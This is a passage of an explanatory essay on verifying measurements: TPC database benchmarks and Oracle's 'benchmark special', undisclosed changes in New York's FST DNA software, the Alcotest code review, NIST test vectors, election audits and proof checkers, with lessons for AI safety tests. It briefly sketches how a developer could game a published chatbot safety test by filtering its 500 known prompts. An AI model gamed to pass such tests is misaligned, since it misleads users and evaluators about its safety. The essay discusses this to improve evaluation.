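Normally, when Oracle's database changed a record, it also saved the information needed to reconstruct the old version, so a long report running at the same time could use that version and stay consistent. A discrete transaction held its changes until the end and did not save that information. This was faster, but a long report that needed the old version would fail with an error. A discrete transaction also could not read its own changes or alter the same block of data twice, and programmers had to know how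 the database physically arranged its records. TPC-A required the system to return the new account balance, so even TPC-A's very simple transaction needed a workaround.

On one DEC machine, Oracle's TPC-B result had risen from 153 to 315 transactions per second between versions 6 and 7. Levine did not attribute all of the increase to discrete transactions, because Oracle had also made other improvements, including to how the test program looked up accounts.

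The matter became a scandal in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a Massachusetts consulting firm, charged that Oracle had built the option solely to run TPC-A quickly. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the report, discrete transactions kept just enough integrity features for the test, and very few users, if any, could use the option in a real application. Standish said Oracle had violated the spirit of the TPC.

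Oracle replied that it had followed the letter of the specification, which neither required vendors to follow its spirit nor forbade features designed with the test in mind. The option was part of a product that anyone could buy, and Oracle's manual described its limits and recommended it to sophisticated users with large databases. Oracle also sued Standish for defamation and trade libel, Tech Monitor reported.

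Berenson, although he worked for a competitor, agreed that the results were valid. Several parties had searched for a violation, and the TPC had rejected the only challenge. He also thought that a ban on "benchmark specials", as such features were called, would be very hard to apply. DEC's database had tuning options that suited only a narrow class of applications, but he did not consider those specials. If a vendor had to produce customers who used the feature, it was unclear how many would be enough. He suspected that people objected mainly because the option was so unlike the rest of Oracle's product. He was less detached than this post suggests. In a 2007 blog post, *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating*, he recalled that he had been "incensed" and that DEC had pushed hard for a ban.

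Auditors had already approved some of the disputed results, but their approval did not settle the dispute, because auditors check a run against the specification, which had no rule on the point. Silicon Graphics even disclosed in its report that it had tested both regular and discrete transactions.

In September 1993 the TPC banned any implementation whose primary purpose was to improve benchmark results without a corresponding real-world use. It dealt with Berenson's difficulty by listing eight questions in the specification instead of a precise definition, and the council decides on the "clear preponderance" of the evidence. The questions include whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether restrictions limit its use outside the test, whether it requires uncommon sophistication, and how many customers use it.

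Discrete transactions would probably have failed on these questions. Oracle did document them, but they came with severe restrictions and required unusual expertise. The ban took effect in June 1994, Oracle had withdrawn all the results by October, and the TPC never ruled on whether the option was allowed.

An AI developer could quite easily build a benchmark special, such as a filter that recognises the 500 published prompts and refuses them, much as some carmakers programmed their cars to recognise an emissions test. The filter would bring the chatbot's score close to 0% but barely help users, who phrase their requests differently. Under a specification like the 1993 TPC-A, the developer could disclose the filter and still pass an audit.

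### Auditors who approve results first

The Oracle affair also showed that a competitor could challenge a result only after publication, by which time the vendor had advertised it and other companies had lost sales. At the time, the TPC only recommended audits, and vendors could hire any independent firm to do them. The council voted in September and December 1993 to make audits compulsory. From January 1, 1994, a TPC-certified auditor had to approve every result before the vendor could publish it.

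The vendor still chose and paid the auditor, so the TPC had to define independence. It barred auditors from gaining financially from the outcome beyond their audit fee, from auditing a test on which they had given performance advice, and from having financial ties to the vendor or any supplier of the tested components. Some AI evaluators now want similar terms. The specification also gave auditors a checklist that included whether the account numbers were random and whether the machines imitating users reported the right response times.

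Shanley judged the new system "very effective", but in 2008 DeWitt and Levine described rumours of benchmark specials as commonplace despite the TPC's best efforts. Both statements may be true, since an auditor can check a random number generator far more easily than a company's reason for developing a feature. The TPC's rulebook (2024) still has sections on challenges, fair use, violations and independent audits.

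### From 33 to 3,692 transactions per second

The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second, and the highest ever was 3,692, almost 112 times as many. The cost per transaction per second fell from $25,500 to $4,873. TPC-A lasted only from 1989 to 1995, and Shanley says that real systems did not improve that much.

Shanley gives four reasons for the rise. Companies had rushed out their first results for bragging rights, with little tuning. Hardware and software got faster. Vendors fixed faults that the test had exposed. They also learned from each other how best to run the test, presumably with help from the Full Disclosure Reports. Customers benefited from the faster machines and the fixes, but not from the poor tuning of the first results or the vendors' growing skill at running the test. Shanley does not say how much each reason contributed, so readers cannot work out from the 112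 how much faster a bank's own system became.

Berenson still credited TPC-A and TPC-B with roughly a tenfold improvement since 1987 in several parts of database software, including the handling of simple queries, and thought nearly every customer had benefited. But he thought the benefits ended in about 1993, because vendors had by then "cracked" the tests. Buyers could no longer tell from the scores which product was better, and he wanted the TPC to retire both tests. DeWitt and Levine add that the major vendors mostly neglected complex queries for about ten years while they competed on simple bank transactions.

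All this happened under full disclosure, and no one needed to cheat. If a chatbot's rate of harmful answers on a published test falls from 20% to 2%, the chatbot may have become safer or just better at this test, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### Licences that forbid publishing a result

The TPC depended on vendors to test their own products partly because the vendors had stopped others from doing so. In the early 1980s David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested several databases and published the results, in which Oracle's product did badly. In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt says that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of his department and demanded that the university fire him, which it refused to do. Oracle then added a term to its licence, known in the industry as the DeWitt clause, that barred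 customers from publishing benchmark results. Most other vendors did the same, though IBM did not.

Microsoft's version of the DeWitt clause, as Moran (2003) quoted it in *The Truth About the TPC*, prohibited customers from disclosing any benchmark results without written approval. Vendors seldom sued, because a lawsuit would have looked bad, but the threat kept many results private. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) cites the threat as the reason many published comparisons do not name the products.

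With outsiders excluded, vendors could choose which results were published. Moran trusted the official TPC figures because auditors had checked them and competitors could challenge them, but noted that no sane vendor would publish a comparison it had lost. An audit establishes that a published result is correct, but it doesn't reveal the results a vendor withholds.

Some companies have since loosened these terms. By January 2020, Amazon's cloud division had a clause, quoted by the database blog Small Datum (2020), under which any company that published benchmarks of Amazon's services agreed that Amazon could publish benchmarks of that company's products, whatever the company's own terms said. Databricks adopted a similar rule in 2021 after a public quarrel with its competitor Snowflake over benchmark results. PlanetScale, another database company, now lets customers publish results if they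 include everything needed to replicate the test (Dicken, *Transparency in benchmarking*).

The old clause has reached some suppliers of AI products. benchANT, a benchmarking company, complains that it is "everywhere" among vector databases, which AI applications use to search documents by meaning. This doesn't show whether companies that supply AI models or safety tests use the clause, and their contracts vary and change. Anyone who plans to publish a safety result for a commercial product should check its current terms for a ban on disclosure or a requirement for prior approval. Publishing a test does little to increase the chance that someone will expose a wrong figure if the vendor forbids customers to publish their results.

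### How far the case applies to AI safety

A published specification did not keep database vendors honest on its own. The strongest evidence comes from 1985 to 1988, when DebitCredit was public, respected and reasonably precise, but vendors did not have to disclose how they ran it, nobody could challenge them and nobody audited them. By Shanley's account, their claims got worse.

It is harder to say which of the later safeguards worked, because the TPC introduced them within about five years, in one industry, while the products were changing quickly. Compulsory audits may have produced most of the improvement, or competitors reading the reports might have been enough once the TPC had banned benchmark specials.

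Speed is also much easier to define than safety. A tester can check whether a transaction changed the right records and time how long it took. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful depends on who is judging and on what the user meant to do with it, so even a long specification leaves more room for dispute. Database buyers could also try a system on their own work before paying and notice if it was slow, while buyers of a safety measurement have no comparable check. If vendors misled buyers about speed, they can probably mislead them more easily about safety, and the TPC's remedies may work less well there.

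One advantage of AI tests is that outsiders can often afford to repeat them. Checking the Silicon Graphics result would have taken an $11 million system, whereas a lab can send 500 prompts to a chatbot over the internet. Database tests have also become cheaper to repeat. During the quarrel with Databricks, Snowflake told readers that they could repeat its result for about $300 and a few clicks, according to Small Datum (2021). At that price, people other than competitors and paid auditors can check the results.

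## Published code: when a program departs from its description

A specification sets out what a measurement should be, but programmers keep changing the program that performs it, often for good reasons and in a hurry. Anyone who reruns a test with little effort is usually running the vendor's own program, so the rerun repeats whatever that program does, whether or not the specification mentions it.

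Suppose the chatbot vendor's specification defines the score as the number of harmful answers divided by 500. The chatbot gives 16 harmful answers, so the score should be 3.2%. But the program sometimes crashes because it cannot read the AI grader's verdict, so an engineer adds a line that skips those answers. If the program skips 20 answers and 6 of them are harmful, it counts only 10 harmful answers and reports 2.0%. Nobody has lied and the specification is still sound, but the program no longer follows it, and another lab that reran the program would also get 2.0%.

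Much the same thing happened in 2011 at a New York City laboratory whose software weighed DNA evidence in criminal cases. Defence experts did not see the code until 2016.

### How the DNA software produced its number

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for samples that mix the DNA of two or three people, such as a swab from a gun several people have handled. The laboratory examined 15 positions on the genome, called loci. At each locus a short pattern repeats, and geneticists call the number of repeats an allele. A person has two alleles per locus, one from each parent, so a three-person mixture can show up to six. A New York trial judge explained in *People v. Thompson* (2019) that the analyst often cannot tell which alleles came from the same person. In small or degraded samples, some alleles also go undetected and stray ones appear.

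FST therefore did not name a contributor. It calculated a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA data. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, that the defendant contributed to the mixture, and Hd is the defence's, that only unknown, unrelated people did. In one of the cases in *Thompson*, involving a gun in a clothes hamper, the ratio was about 21,800. This means the data were about 21,800 times more probable if the defendant and two unknown people had contributed than if three unknown people had. The odds that he touched the gun would also depend on the other evidence, so the ratio does not mean those odds were 21,800 to 1.

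The program calculated a ratio for each locus and multiplied the ratios. If three loci give 10, 0.5 and 15, the result is 75. The second locus favors the defense, and leaving it out doubles the result to 150. The laboratory described the ratios in words: 1 to 10 was "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "strong" and anything higher "very strong". Leaving out the second locus therefore changes the support from "moderate" to "strong". FST did the calculation four times, with allele frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and the laboratory reported the lowest result.

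### The 97% rule

FST went into use on April 7, 2011. The next day it produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. According to Judge Chun's summary in *People v Burrus* (2023), Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory, explained in court that a programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code. The laboratory took FST offline and restored the old line. Adele Mitchell, one of FST's creators, also added a safeguard against negative ratios. If the frequencies of the alleles seen at a locus added up to 97% or more in any of the four populations, the program left that locus out, in effect giving it a ratio of 1.

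Such a locus usually carries little information. If the alleles in the mixture make up 97% of a population's total, about 94% of people (0.97²) have only alleles there that also appear in the mixture, so the locus can help rule out only the other 6%. But an innocent defendant may be among that 6%, and loses this evidence when the program drops the locus. The rule can also help a defendant, such as one with a rare allele that appears in the mixture.

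The laboratory reran some of its validation samples and 1,246 profiles of people who had not contributed to them, and O'Connor thought this showed that FST was working properly. The laboratory did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST. Eugene Lien, another assistant director, wrote in a 2017 affidavit that this was because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". Fourteen outside auditors had spent four days at the laboratory in 2012 and recorded no findings. According to the letter that followed, there had been no software upgrades since 2010. O'Connor testified that auditors check whether a protocol meets the standard but do not run the software.

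The validation study could not have revealed the rule either, because the laboratory carried it out before the rule existed. The study covered 439 mixtures and more than half a million comparisons with non-contributors, but the program it tested was slightly different from the one that juries heard about. According to slides on the National Academies website, "Laboratory validation studies are *not* software verification and validation." A laboratory's validation study checks whether the outputs look right on a set of samples, while verification checks whether the program does what its specification requires and has to be repeated after each change.

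### From the first code review to publication

For more than five years the laboratory refused defence requests for FST's source code, its development records and the program itself, even under a protective order that would have bound the experts to secrecy. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to hand over the code on those terms.

The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, and his colleagues ran FST on the validation sample "Pen B" and got a different ratio from the one in the laboratory's validation report. They traced the difference to the function CheckFrequencyForRemoval. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) gives this account and quotes an email from Adams.

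The experts' findings stayed under seal until 2017, when the journalism organisation ProPublica and a Yale law clinic persuaded the judge to release the findings and the code. ProPublica then put the code online. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations and had replaced it with a commercial program, STRmix.

### What the rule did to the results

The release allowed outsiders to measure the rule's effect. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) compared two copies of FST, one with the rule and one without, on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The rule removed at least one locus in 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%.

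They first compared each mixture with the people who had contributed to it. To see what might happen to innocent people, they then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. The table uses the lowest of the four ratios, which the laboratory would have reported. Some of its figures are sums of values from the paper's tables.

| | Known contributors | Non-contributors |
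|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | All 439 | 40 affected by the rule |
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Verbal label changed | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| Change towards inclusion | 12 | 42 |
| Change towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |
| Ratio on the wrong side of 1, without the rule | 255 | 23 |
| Ratio on the wrong side of 1, with the rule | 257 | 23 |

The 2.9% figure understates the rule's effect where it applied. It is a share of all 1,245 comparisons, but only results for the 104 affected mixtures could change. Of the roughly 300 comparisons for those mixtures, about one in eight got a different label.

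The results for non-contributors are harder to interpret. Matthews and colleagues conclude from a plot of all four ratios for each comparison that the rule skewed results towards false inclusion, making non-contributors look more like contributors. But in their table of verbal labels, more labels moved towards exclusion, the correct direction for these people, than towards inclusion. The plot and the table can both be right because nearly all the ratios were far below 1, where even a large change may not change the label.

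Matthews and colleagues also report a false inclusion rate of 0.08%, against 0.03% in the laboratory's validation study. The rule did not cause the difference, since there were 23 false inclusions with or without it. The researchers picked the 40 mixtures from those that triggered the rule, and such mixtures may be harder to interpret.

The total stayed the same, but some individual results changed. With the rule on, five comparisons newly implicated a non-contributor (one of them had previously been at exactly 1). Five others stopped doing so according to the paper's table, though its text says four. Those offsetting changes would not help an innocent defendant in the first group, who could not have found out that the program had dropped a locus.

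Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory intended to disadvantage defendants, and they call the number of affected samples modest. They criticize the laboratory for making a sloppy fix and telling nobody. They also note that experts generally believe a mixture has no true likelihood ratio, even if it was made in a laboratory. The retest therefore measured how far the program had departed from its published description, but could not show that following the description gave the right answer.

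### The reply from Buckleton and Curran

John Buckleton and James Curran, two New Zealand specialists in DNA statistics, think critics have made far too much of the rule. Buckleton later testified in *Burrus* that they wrote *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) because people working for the defence were publicly making significant misstatements about FST. Neither side is detached. Matthews's co-authors include Adams and two New York defence lawyers. Buckleton helped create STRmix, the product that replaced FST, and he and Curran were prosecution witnesses in *Burrus*.

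Buckleton and colleagues first argue that nobody hid the rule. A comment in plain English above the function explains what it does, and Curran testified that somebody trying to conceal the rule would have made the code hard to follow. The rule was missing from the published paper on FST, but Mitchell told Buckleton that it was dropped during late editing, and Buckleton found that plausible. This is a fair answer to a charge of fraud, but it does little to help a defendant who could not read the comment. Buckleton and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory released the code only after a court ordered it to.

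Their second argument is that the rule did not favour the prosecution. Curran and Buckleton, with others, wrote a near copy of FST from the published code to study it. On average, dropping a locus favoured the defendant when the mixture showed six alleles there and favoured the prosecution when it showed five. Defendants with rare alleles usually gained, and those with common alleles often lost. In Pen B, the three loci that the program left out should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Leaving out all three divided the overall ratio by their product, about 2.2, although dropping only the first would have raised it. The near copy did not use the laboratory's own allele frequencies, a difference Curran considered unimportant for this purpose.

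Buckleton and colleagues interpret the results of Matthews and colleagues similarly. They agree that the rule tended to lower the ratios of true contributors and raise those of non-contributors, which they call "clearly" undesirable, but they judge the effect small. O'Connor added that the vast majority of non-contributors still had ratios well below 1. Buckleton also doubted that the rule had been needed, because he thought the laboratory's other changes had already fixed the negative ratio.

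The two camps are fairly close on the size of the effect. They differ more over whether a small average effect excuses the secrecy. That excuse seems weak to me because courts decide cases one defendant at a time, and a small average effect can still include defendants whose labels changed.

### Testing or reading the code

The third argument applies to much more than FST. Buckleton and colleagues list 18 faults found in DNA programs after release, 14 of them in STRmix, and state that users or testers discovered every one, none by reading code. They add five failures from other fields, including the Therac-25 radiation machine and Volkswagen's emissions software, and find the same pattern. In their view, reading a small part of the code helps to explain an odd result only after somebody has noticed it.

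Their best example is EuroForMix, a DNA program whose code is public. For one four-person mixture, it gave a ratio that strongly excluded a person whose DNA was in the sample, while STRmix strongly included the same person. The developer found the mistake in how the program handled alleles not visible in the mixture. Buckleton and colleagues could not find it in the code, even after somebody pointed them to the right area. After the correction, 9 of 52 ratios for true contributors changed by a factor of more than 1,000. The error was much larger than FST's, even though anyone could have read the code.

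Prosecutors have used this argument to keep code closed. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program, be disclosed under a protective order. Elson (2021), in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, asked the court to reconsider, arguing that "science means testing" and that testing had exposed the rule in FST. Elson quoted *What can forensic probabilistic genotyping software developers learn* (2021), in which Buckleton, Curran and two colleagues called the rule "minor and largely innocuous".

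But the defence could not have tested FST without the court order, since the laboratory had withheld the program as well as the code. Outsiders can test some programs without seeing the code, but they still need to be able to run them. The Pen B result looked wrong only because the defence could compare it with the ratio in the validation report, and the defence then needed the code to explain the discrepancy. Buckleton and colleagues themselves accept that a code review could have found the rule. Their list of faults, which they describe as a non-random sample, leaves out a well-known case in which reviewers did find an error in the code.

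### The Alcotest and the third breath sample

In *State v. Chun*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008, people accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol device made by Draeger. Experts for the defence and for Draeger examined its source code.

The Alcotest measures each breath sample twice, with infrared light and with an electrochemical cell, so two samples give four readings. If the readings agree closely enough, the device reports the lowest of them, truncated to two decimal places. If they don't, the driver gives a third sample.

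The code review found a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program stores more data than it has reserved space for and can overwrite other data. In the Alcotest, this could produce a wrong final result when a third sample was taken. Tests in which the first two samples agreed could not have exposed the fault. A tester would have had to produce two samples that disagreed, take a third and check the arithmetic.

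The court still held the device reliable enough for its results to serve as evidence, on conditions. One was a corrective formula for cases with three samples. The printed report lists the individual readings, so a lawyer with a calculator can apply the rule that the program should have followed. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take two of the samples and average their four readings.
2. Accept the pair if every reading is within 0.005 of the average or within 5% of it, whichever allows more.
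3. Report the lowest of the four readings, cut to two decimal places.

Suppose the first sample reads 0.091 and 0.093, the second 0.106 and 0.108, and the third 0.104 and 0.107. The first sample does not agree with either of the others. The second and third average 0.10625, and all four of their readings are within 5% of that, so the correct result is 0.10. A program that confused the samples might report 0.09 instead, which is below the 0.10 at which New Jersey's penalties became heavier. The court could correct the result by recomputation from the recorded readings, without needing the driver or the device.

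The court also required the printed report to identify the software version, and required notice of later software changes. These orders addressed the danger that police would use a different program from the one a court had approved.

The review did not show that the Alcotest was generally inaccurate. The overflow did not affect results from two samples. Defence experts also criticised how Draeger wrote the code, but untidy code can still calculate correctly, and the court wanted evidence that a fault affected the readings.

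### Protective orders, public release and validation data

Companies that sell forensic software usually resist disclosing their code by claiming it is a trade secret. Courts have mostly sided with them. Buckleton and colleagues cite a list of rulings kept by TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, in which judges "overwhelmingly" refused defendants access. Elson lists several courts that heard experts from both sides and decided validation studies were enough. Matthews and colleagues report the opposing view that a defendant's right to confront the evidence should outweigh a vendor's commercial interests. On this view, vendors already have an advantage once courts have accepted their product.

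Review under a protective order is the usual compromise, and Buckleton and colleagues favour a strict form of it. They believe that defendants should "unambiguously" have access to the code, but under supervision and a confidentiality agreement. STRmix's developers also lend the defence a working copy of the program for 60 days at a time, so the defence can run as many tests as it can afford. That is far more than New York offered. Under a protective order, however, what one defendant's expert learns may not reach anyone else. The 2016 review of FST uncovered the rule, but other defendants could not use the findings until the judge unsealed them.

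Public release solved that problem. Matthews and colleagues could measure the effect of the rule, and Curran and Buckleton could use the same code to contest its importance. The judge in *Thompson* observed that, before the release, many scientists could not comfortably form an opinion about a program they could not fully study. But released code can still be hard to use. O'Connor testified that two scientists, one of them at NIST, could not install FST after the laboratory shared it with them. Matthews and colleagues had to configure a database and write extra scripts before they could run it on hundreds of samples.

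The most useful release includes the validation data. The laboratory never published the data from its 439 mixtures. It handed them over on paper in 2012, under a settlement in another case, *People v Collins*, and the defence team scanned the pages and typed out part of the data. Without those pages, the Pen B discrepancy would not have been found and there would have been no retest. A vendor of an AI safety test can easily do better by releasing the recorded answers and grades along with the code, unless they are dangerous or secret. An outsider can then check whether the published program turns those answers into the published score.

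Even a vendor that keeps its code secret could follow New Jersey's example by printing the version on every result and announcing changes. If New York had required this in 2011, defence lawyers would have known that the FST in use was no longer the version the state had approved.

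## Checking results without trusting the program

Nathaniel Adams and his colleagues could tell that FST had a problem because they had a second number to compare with its output. Some fields plan for this from the start by having outsiders check each result against something the program cannot influence. It then matters much less who wrote the program or whether anybody has read it, but it is difficult to find something to compare the result with.

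### Known answers in cryptography

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good one, nobody can in practice find two files with the same fingerprint, so a phone can use it to detect tampering with a software update. NIST publishes an exact specification for each hash function it approves, so programs written independently from that specification should produce the same fingerprint for the same file.

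Suppose a company has written its own version of SHA-256, one of the approved functions. A tester can check it in three steps:

1. Take the text "abc", which a computer stores as 24 bits.
2. Run it through the company's program, which should return 64 characters.
3. Compare them with the published answer, which begins ba7816bf and ends f20015ad. (The web page *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* gives it in full.)

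If one character differs, the program is wrong. The tester does not have to read the code, trust the company or make any judgement.

Cryptographers call these pairs of inputs and answers test vectors. NIST publishes many of them for programmers to use, but it warns in *CAVP Testing* that using them does not replace official validation. One reason is that a program could pass by merely storing the published answers.

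NIST and the Canadian government founded the official process, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, in July 1995. Vendors must go through it before US federal agencies can deploy their cryptographic products, so they have a strong reason to take part. Accredited laboratories originally generated and marked the tests. The volume of work outgrew the people available, as NIST explains in *ACVP*, and around 2019 NIST began moving the tests to its own automated servers. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes the exchange:

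1. The vendor's side registers what the program can do, such as which lengths of message it accepts.
2. The server generates test messages to match and sends them.
3. The vendor's side runs them through the program and returns the outputs.
4. The server checks the outputs and returns a verdict.

Anyone can practise on a free demonstration server, but only an accredited laboratory can use the server that leads to a certificate. NIST receives only outputs, never the program, so a vendor could in principle produce them with somebody else's software. This is one reason to have a laboratory between the vendor and NIST.

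NIST's predecessor was already concerned about cheating on a fixed set of questions in 1977, when it published tests for an earlier encryption standard. Mouha and Celi, in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, quote its wish to verify that a device "has not been designed just to pass the [fixed] test set". The remedy was the Monte Carlo test. For a hash function, the test starts from a random seed and computes a chain of 1,000 fingerprints, each from the previous three, then repeats this 99 times, each time starting from the last result. A single wrong output almost certainly makes all the later ones wrong. Because each test uses a new seed, nobody can store the answers beforehand. The TPC had to judge a vendor's motives to decide whether a feature was a benchmark special, but random inputs largely avoid that question because a program that answers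 them correctly must be doing the calculation.

But a program can pass all these tests and still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Mouha and Celi, who both worked at NIST, found that 11 of the 12 hash functions in CoreCrypto, the cryptographic library in iPhones and Macs, went into an endless loop on messages of 4 gigabytes or more. The library was part of 20 validated products. Validation had missed the bug because its longest test message was about 8 kilobytes. Mouha and Celi proposed a test with messages of several gigabytes, and *ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) includes it as an option. The vendor chooses a size of 1, 2, 4 or 8 gigabytes, and the two smaller sizes would not have revealed Apple's bug.

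A validation certificate shows that a product passed the tests in use when the certificate was issued. In September 2006, NIST added a test for a vulnerability in RSA signatures and strongly suggested that vendors retest products it had already validated, according to *Symmetric Key*, an archived NIST page on its standards.

The known answers also have to be right. In *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) tested the reference programs that designers had submitted to a NIST competition for a new hash function, and found bugs in 41 of 86. Every submitted version of one finalist, BLAKE, had the same bug, so comparing the versions might never have exposed it. The bug went unnoticed for seven years and let an attacker change a message without changing its hash. A tester can catch this kind of bug without a known answer by changing the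 message and checking that the hash changes too. Software testers use this method, called metamorphic testing, to check whether two outputs relate as they should when the correct value of each is unknown.

### Paper ballots and software independence

Nobody knows the right answer to an election in advance. What voters can do is leave a record that the counting software cannot alter.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may even report the wrong winner, as long as the system leaves evidence that could reveal the error. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory does not qualify, but it would if it also printed each vote on paper for the voter to check. If officials can legally use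 the paper to correct the result without a new election, Rivest and Wack call the system strongly software-independent.

They proposed this because they doubted that testing and certification could ever be enough. Finding every error in a large program is impossible or extremely expensive. Officials can confirm that a machine is running the certified version, but this does not show that the certified version is free of errors. (New Jersey's order to print the Alcotest's software version has the same limit.)

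Voting errors in two American counties show the difference a paper record can make. In 2004, voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, permanently lost more than 4,000 votes because of a programming error. In June 2006, misconfigured scanners in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, miscounted absentee ballots in every contest and reported the wrong winner in two. The Iowa voters had marked paper ballots, so a hand recount corrected the results. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes both cases but warns that a paper trail doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it, that examining it will be affordable or that officials have kept the paper safe.

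### How many ballots to check

A risk-limiting audit addresses the first two of these problems. Auditors compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and keep sampling until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether through a bug, a mistake or fraud. With a limit of 5%, an audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The share of all audited results that remain wrong should be lower than 5%, since most were probably right to begin with and the audit cannot make those wrong.

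The most efficient kind is a comparison audit, which needs the machine's record of each ballot. Suppose 10,000 people vote, and the machine reports 5,500 votes for candidate A and 4,500 for B.

1. Officials publish the machine's record of every ballot, and anyone can add the records up to check the totals.
2. They roll dice in public and enter the result into a published random-number program, which picks the ballots.
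3. People read those ballots and compare each one with the machine's record.
4. If enough ballots match, the audit stops. Otherwise they draw more.

A's margin is 1,000 votes, or 10% of the ballots. Each ballot for B that the machine counted for A changes the margin by two votes, so for B to have tied or won, the machine must have misread at least 500 ballots, or 5% of the total. If it did, the chance that a randomly drawn ballot is not one of these is at most 0.95, and the chance that n draws all miss them is at most 0.95ⁿ. For 59 draws this is 4.8%, just under the limit.

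The standard method draws slightly more. The general formula is in a set of Berkeley course notes, *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*. If no ballot differs from its record, the audit can stop once

(1 − m/2γ)ⁿ ≤ α,

where α is the risk limit, m is the margin as a share of all ballots and γ is a safety factor of 1.03905, which keeps a single badly misread ballot from forcing a full count. With m = 0.10 and α = 0.05, this requires 61 ballots. Lindeman and Stark use a more cautious approximation that people can work out with a pencil:

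n ≥ 2γ × ln(1/α) / m.

The formula is given only for a 10% risk limit, where the numerator is 4.8 and a 10-point margin requires 48 ballots. For a 5% risk limit, the numerator is 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 = 6.23. Dividing by the margin, 0.10, gives 62.3, so 63 ballots are enough.

The formula does not include the number of votes cast, so 63 ballots would also be enough for ten million voters. The margin has a much larger effect, and a one-point margin would require 623 ballots. Discrepancies also increase the sample size. At a 10-point margin, a ballot that the machine counted for A adds about 14 ballots to the sample if it has no valid vote, and about 70 if it is really for B.

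Merced County, California, audited its mayoral election this way in November 2011. Its machines could not report how they had read each ballot, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots, and a PhD student, Kai Wang, wrote software to interpret the images. Nobody had to trust that software either. The county posted Wang's readings online before the audit, so anyone could check that they did not change. The four people present each supplied two digits for the random-number program used to draw ballots. The official winner had led by 194 votes. All 198 ballots drawn matched Wang's readings, which confirmed the outcome at a 10% risk limit.

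Without a record of each ballot, an audit has to examine far more ballots. Georgia's 2022 audit compared whole batches and tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, while Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. A small sample also makes the audit easier to watch. Benaloh and colleagues point out that a right to observe does little good if ten teams count in separate offices for four days and no single person can follow them. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" if officials cannot show that nobody altered, added or lost any ballots.

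### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a result can come with the evidence for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, on November 23, 2026. Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a free program that checks proofs.

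The theorem concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same, but for a table with 20 rows, a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps, while computing the permanent from its definition takes about 2.4 quintillion products. Faster methods for the permanent exist, but the theorem rules out any method whose number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the number of rows.

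To use Lean, a mathematician (or an AI) writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small core program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. Anyone can download the files and run the check. Lean could have a bug, but other programmers have written separate checkers for the same proofs, so nobody has to rely on one program.

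Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. The statement depends on definitions of the permanent, of a computation and of its length. Suppose the definition of a computation mistakenly allowed only additions. The theorem would then be trivially true, because additions alone cannot produce ad + bc, and Lean would accept the proof. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, and check the axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list. This is far less work than reading the proof. They can also test the definitions on a case they understand, such as the determinant. It should have a short computation, but under the faulty definition it would have none, because ad − bc also needs multiplication.

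Machine-checked proofs can also cover software. According to hasheddan, in *Apple publishes corecrypto*, Apple has published proofs that its code for two quantum-resistant algorithms follows the federal standards. Such a proof can cover every input the standard allows, including lengths no tester thought to try, but it does not show that the standard itself is secure.

### What AI safety tests can borrow

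All these checks depend on a reference outside the program, such as a published answer, a paper ballot or a formal statement. No such reference exists for judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. No standards body publishes the correct verdict on each possible answer, and nobody has a formal definition of harm that Lean could use.

The scoring program is an exception, because its output is exactly right or wrong. A vendor can publish test vectors for it, which are small files of invented verdicts, each with the score the specification requires. A file of ten answers, with the only harmful verdict in an unusual format, would have exposed the program that skipped verdicts it could not read. The correct score is 10%, and the faulty program would return 0%.

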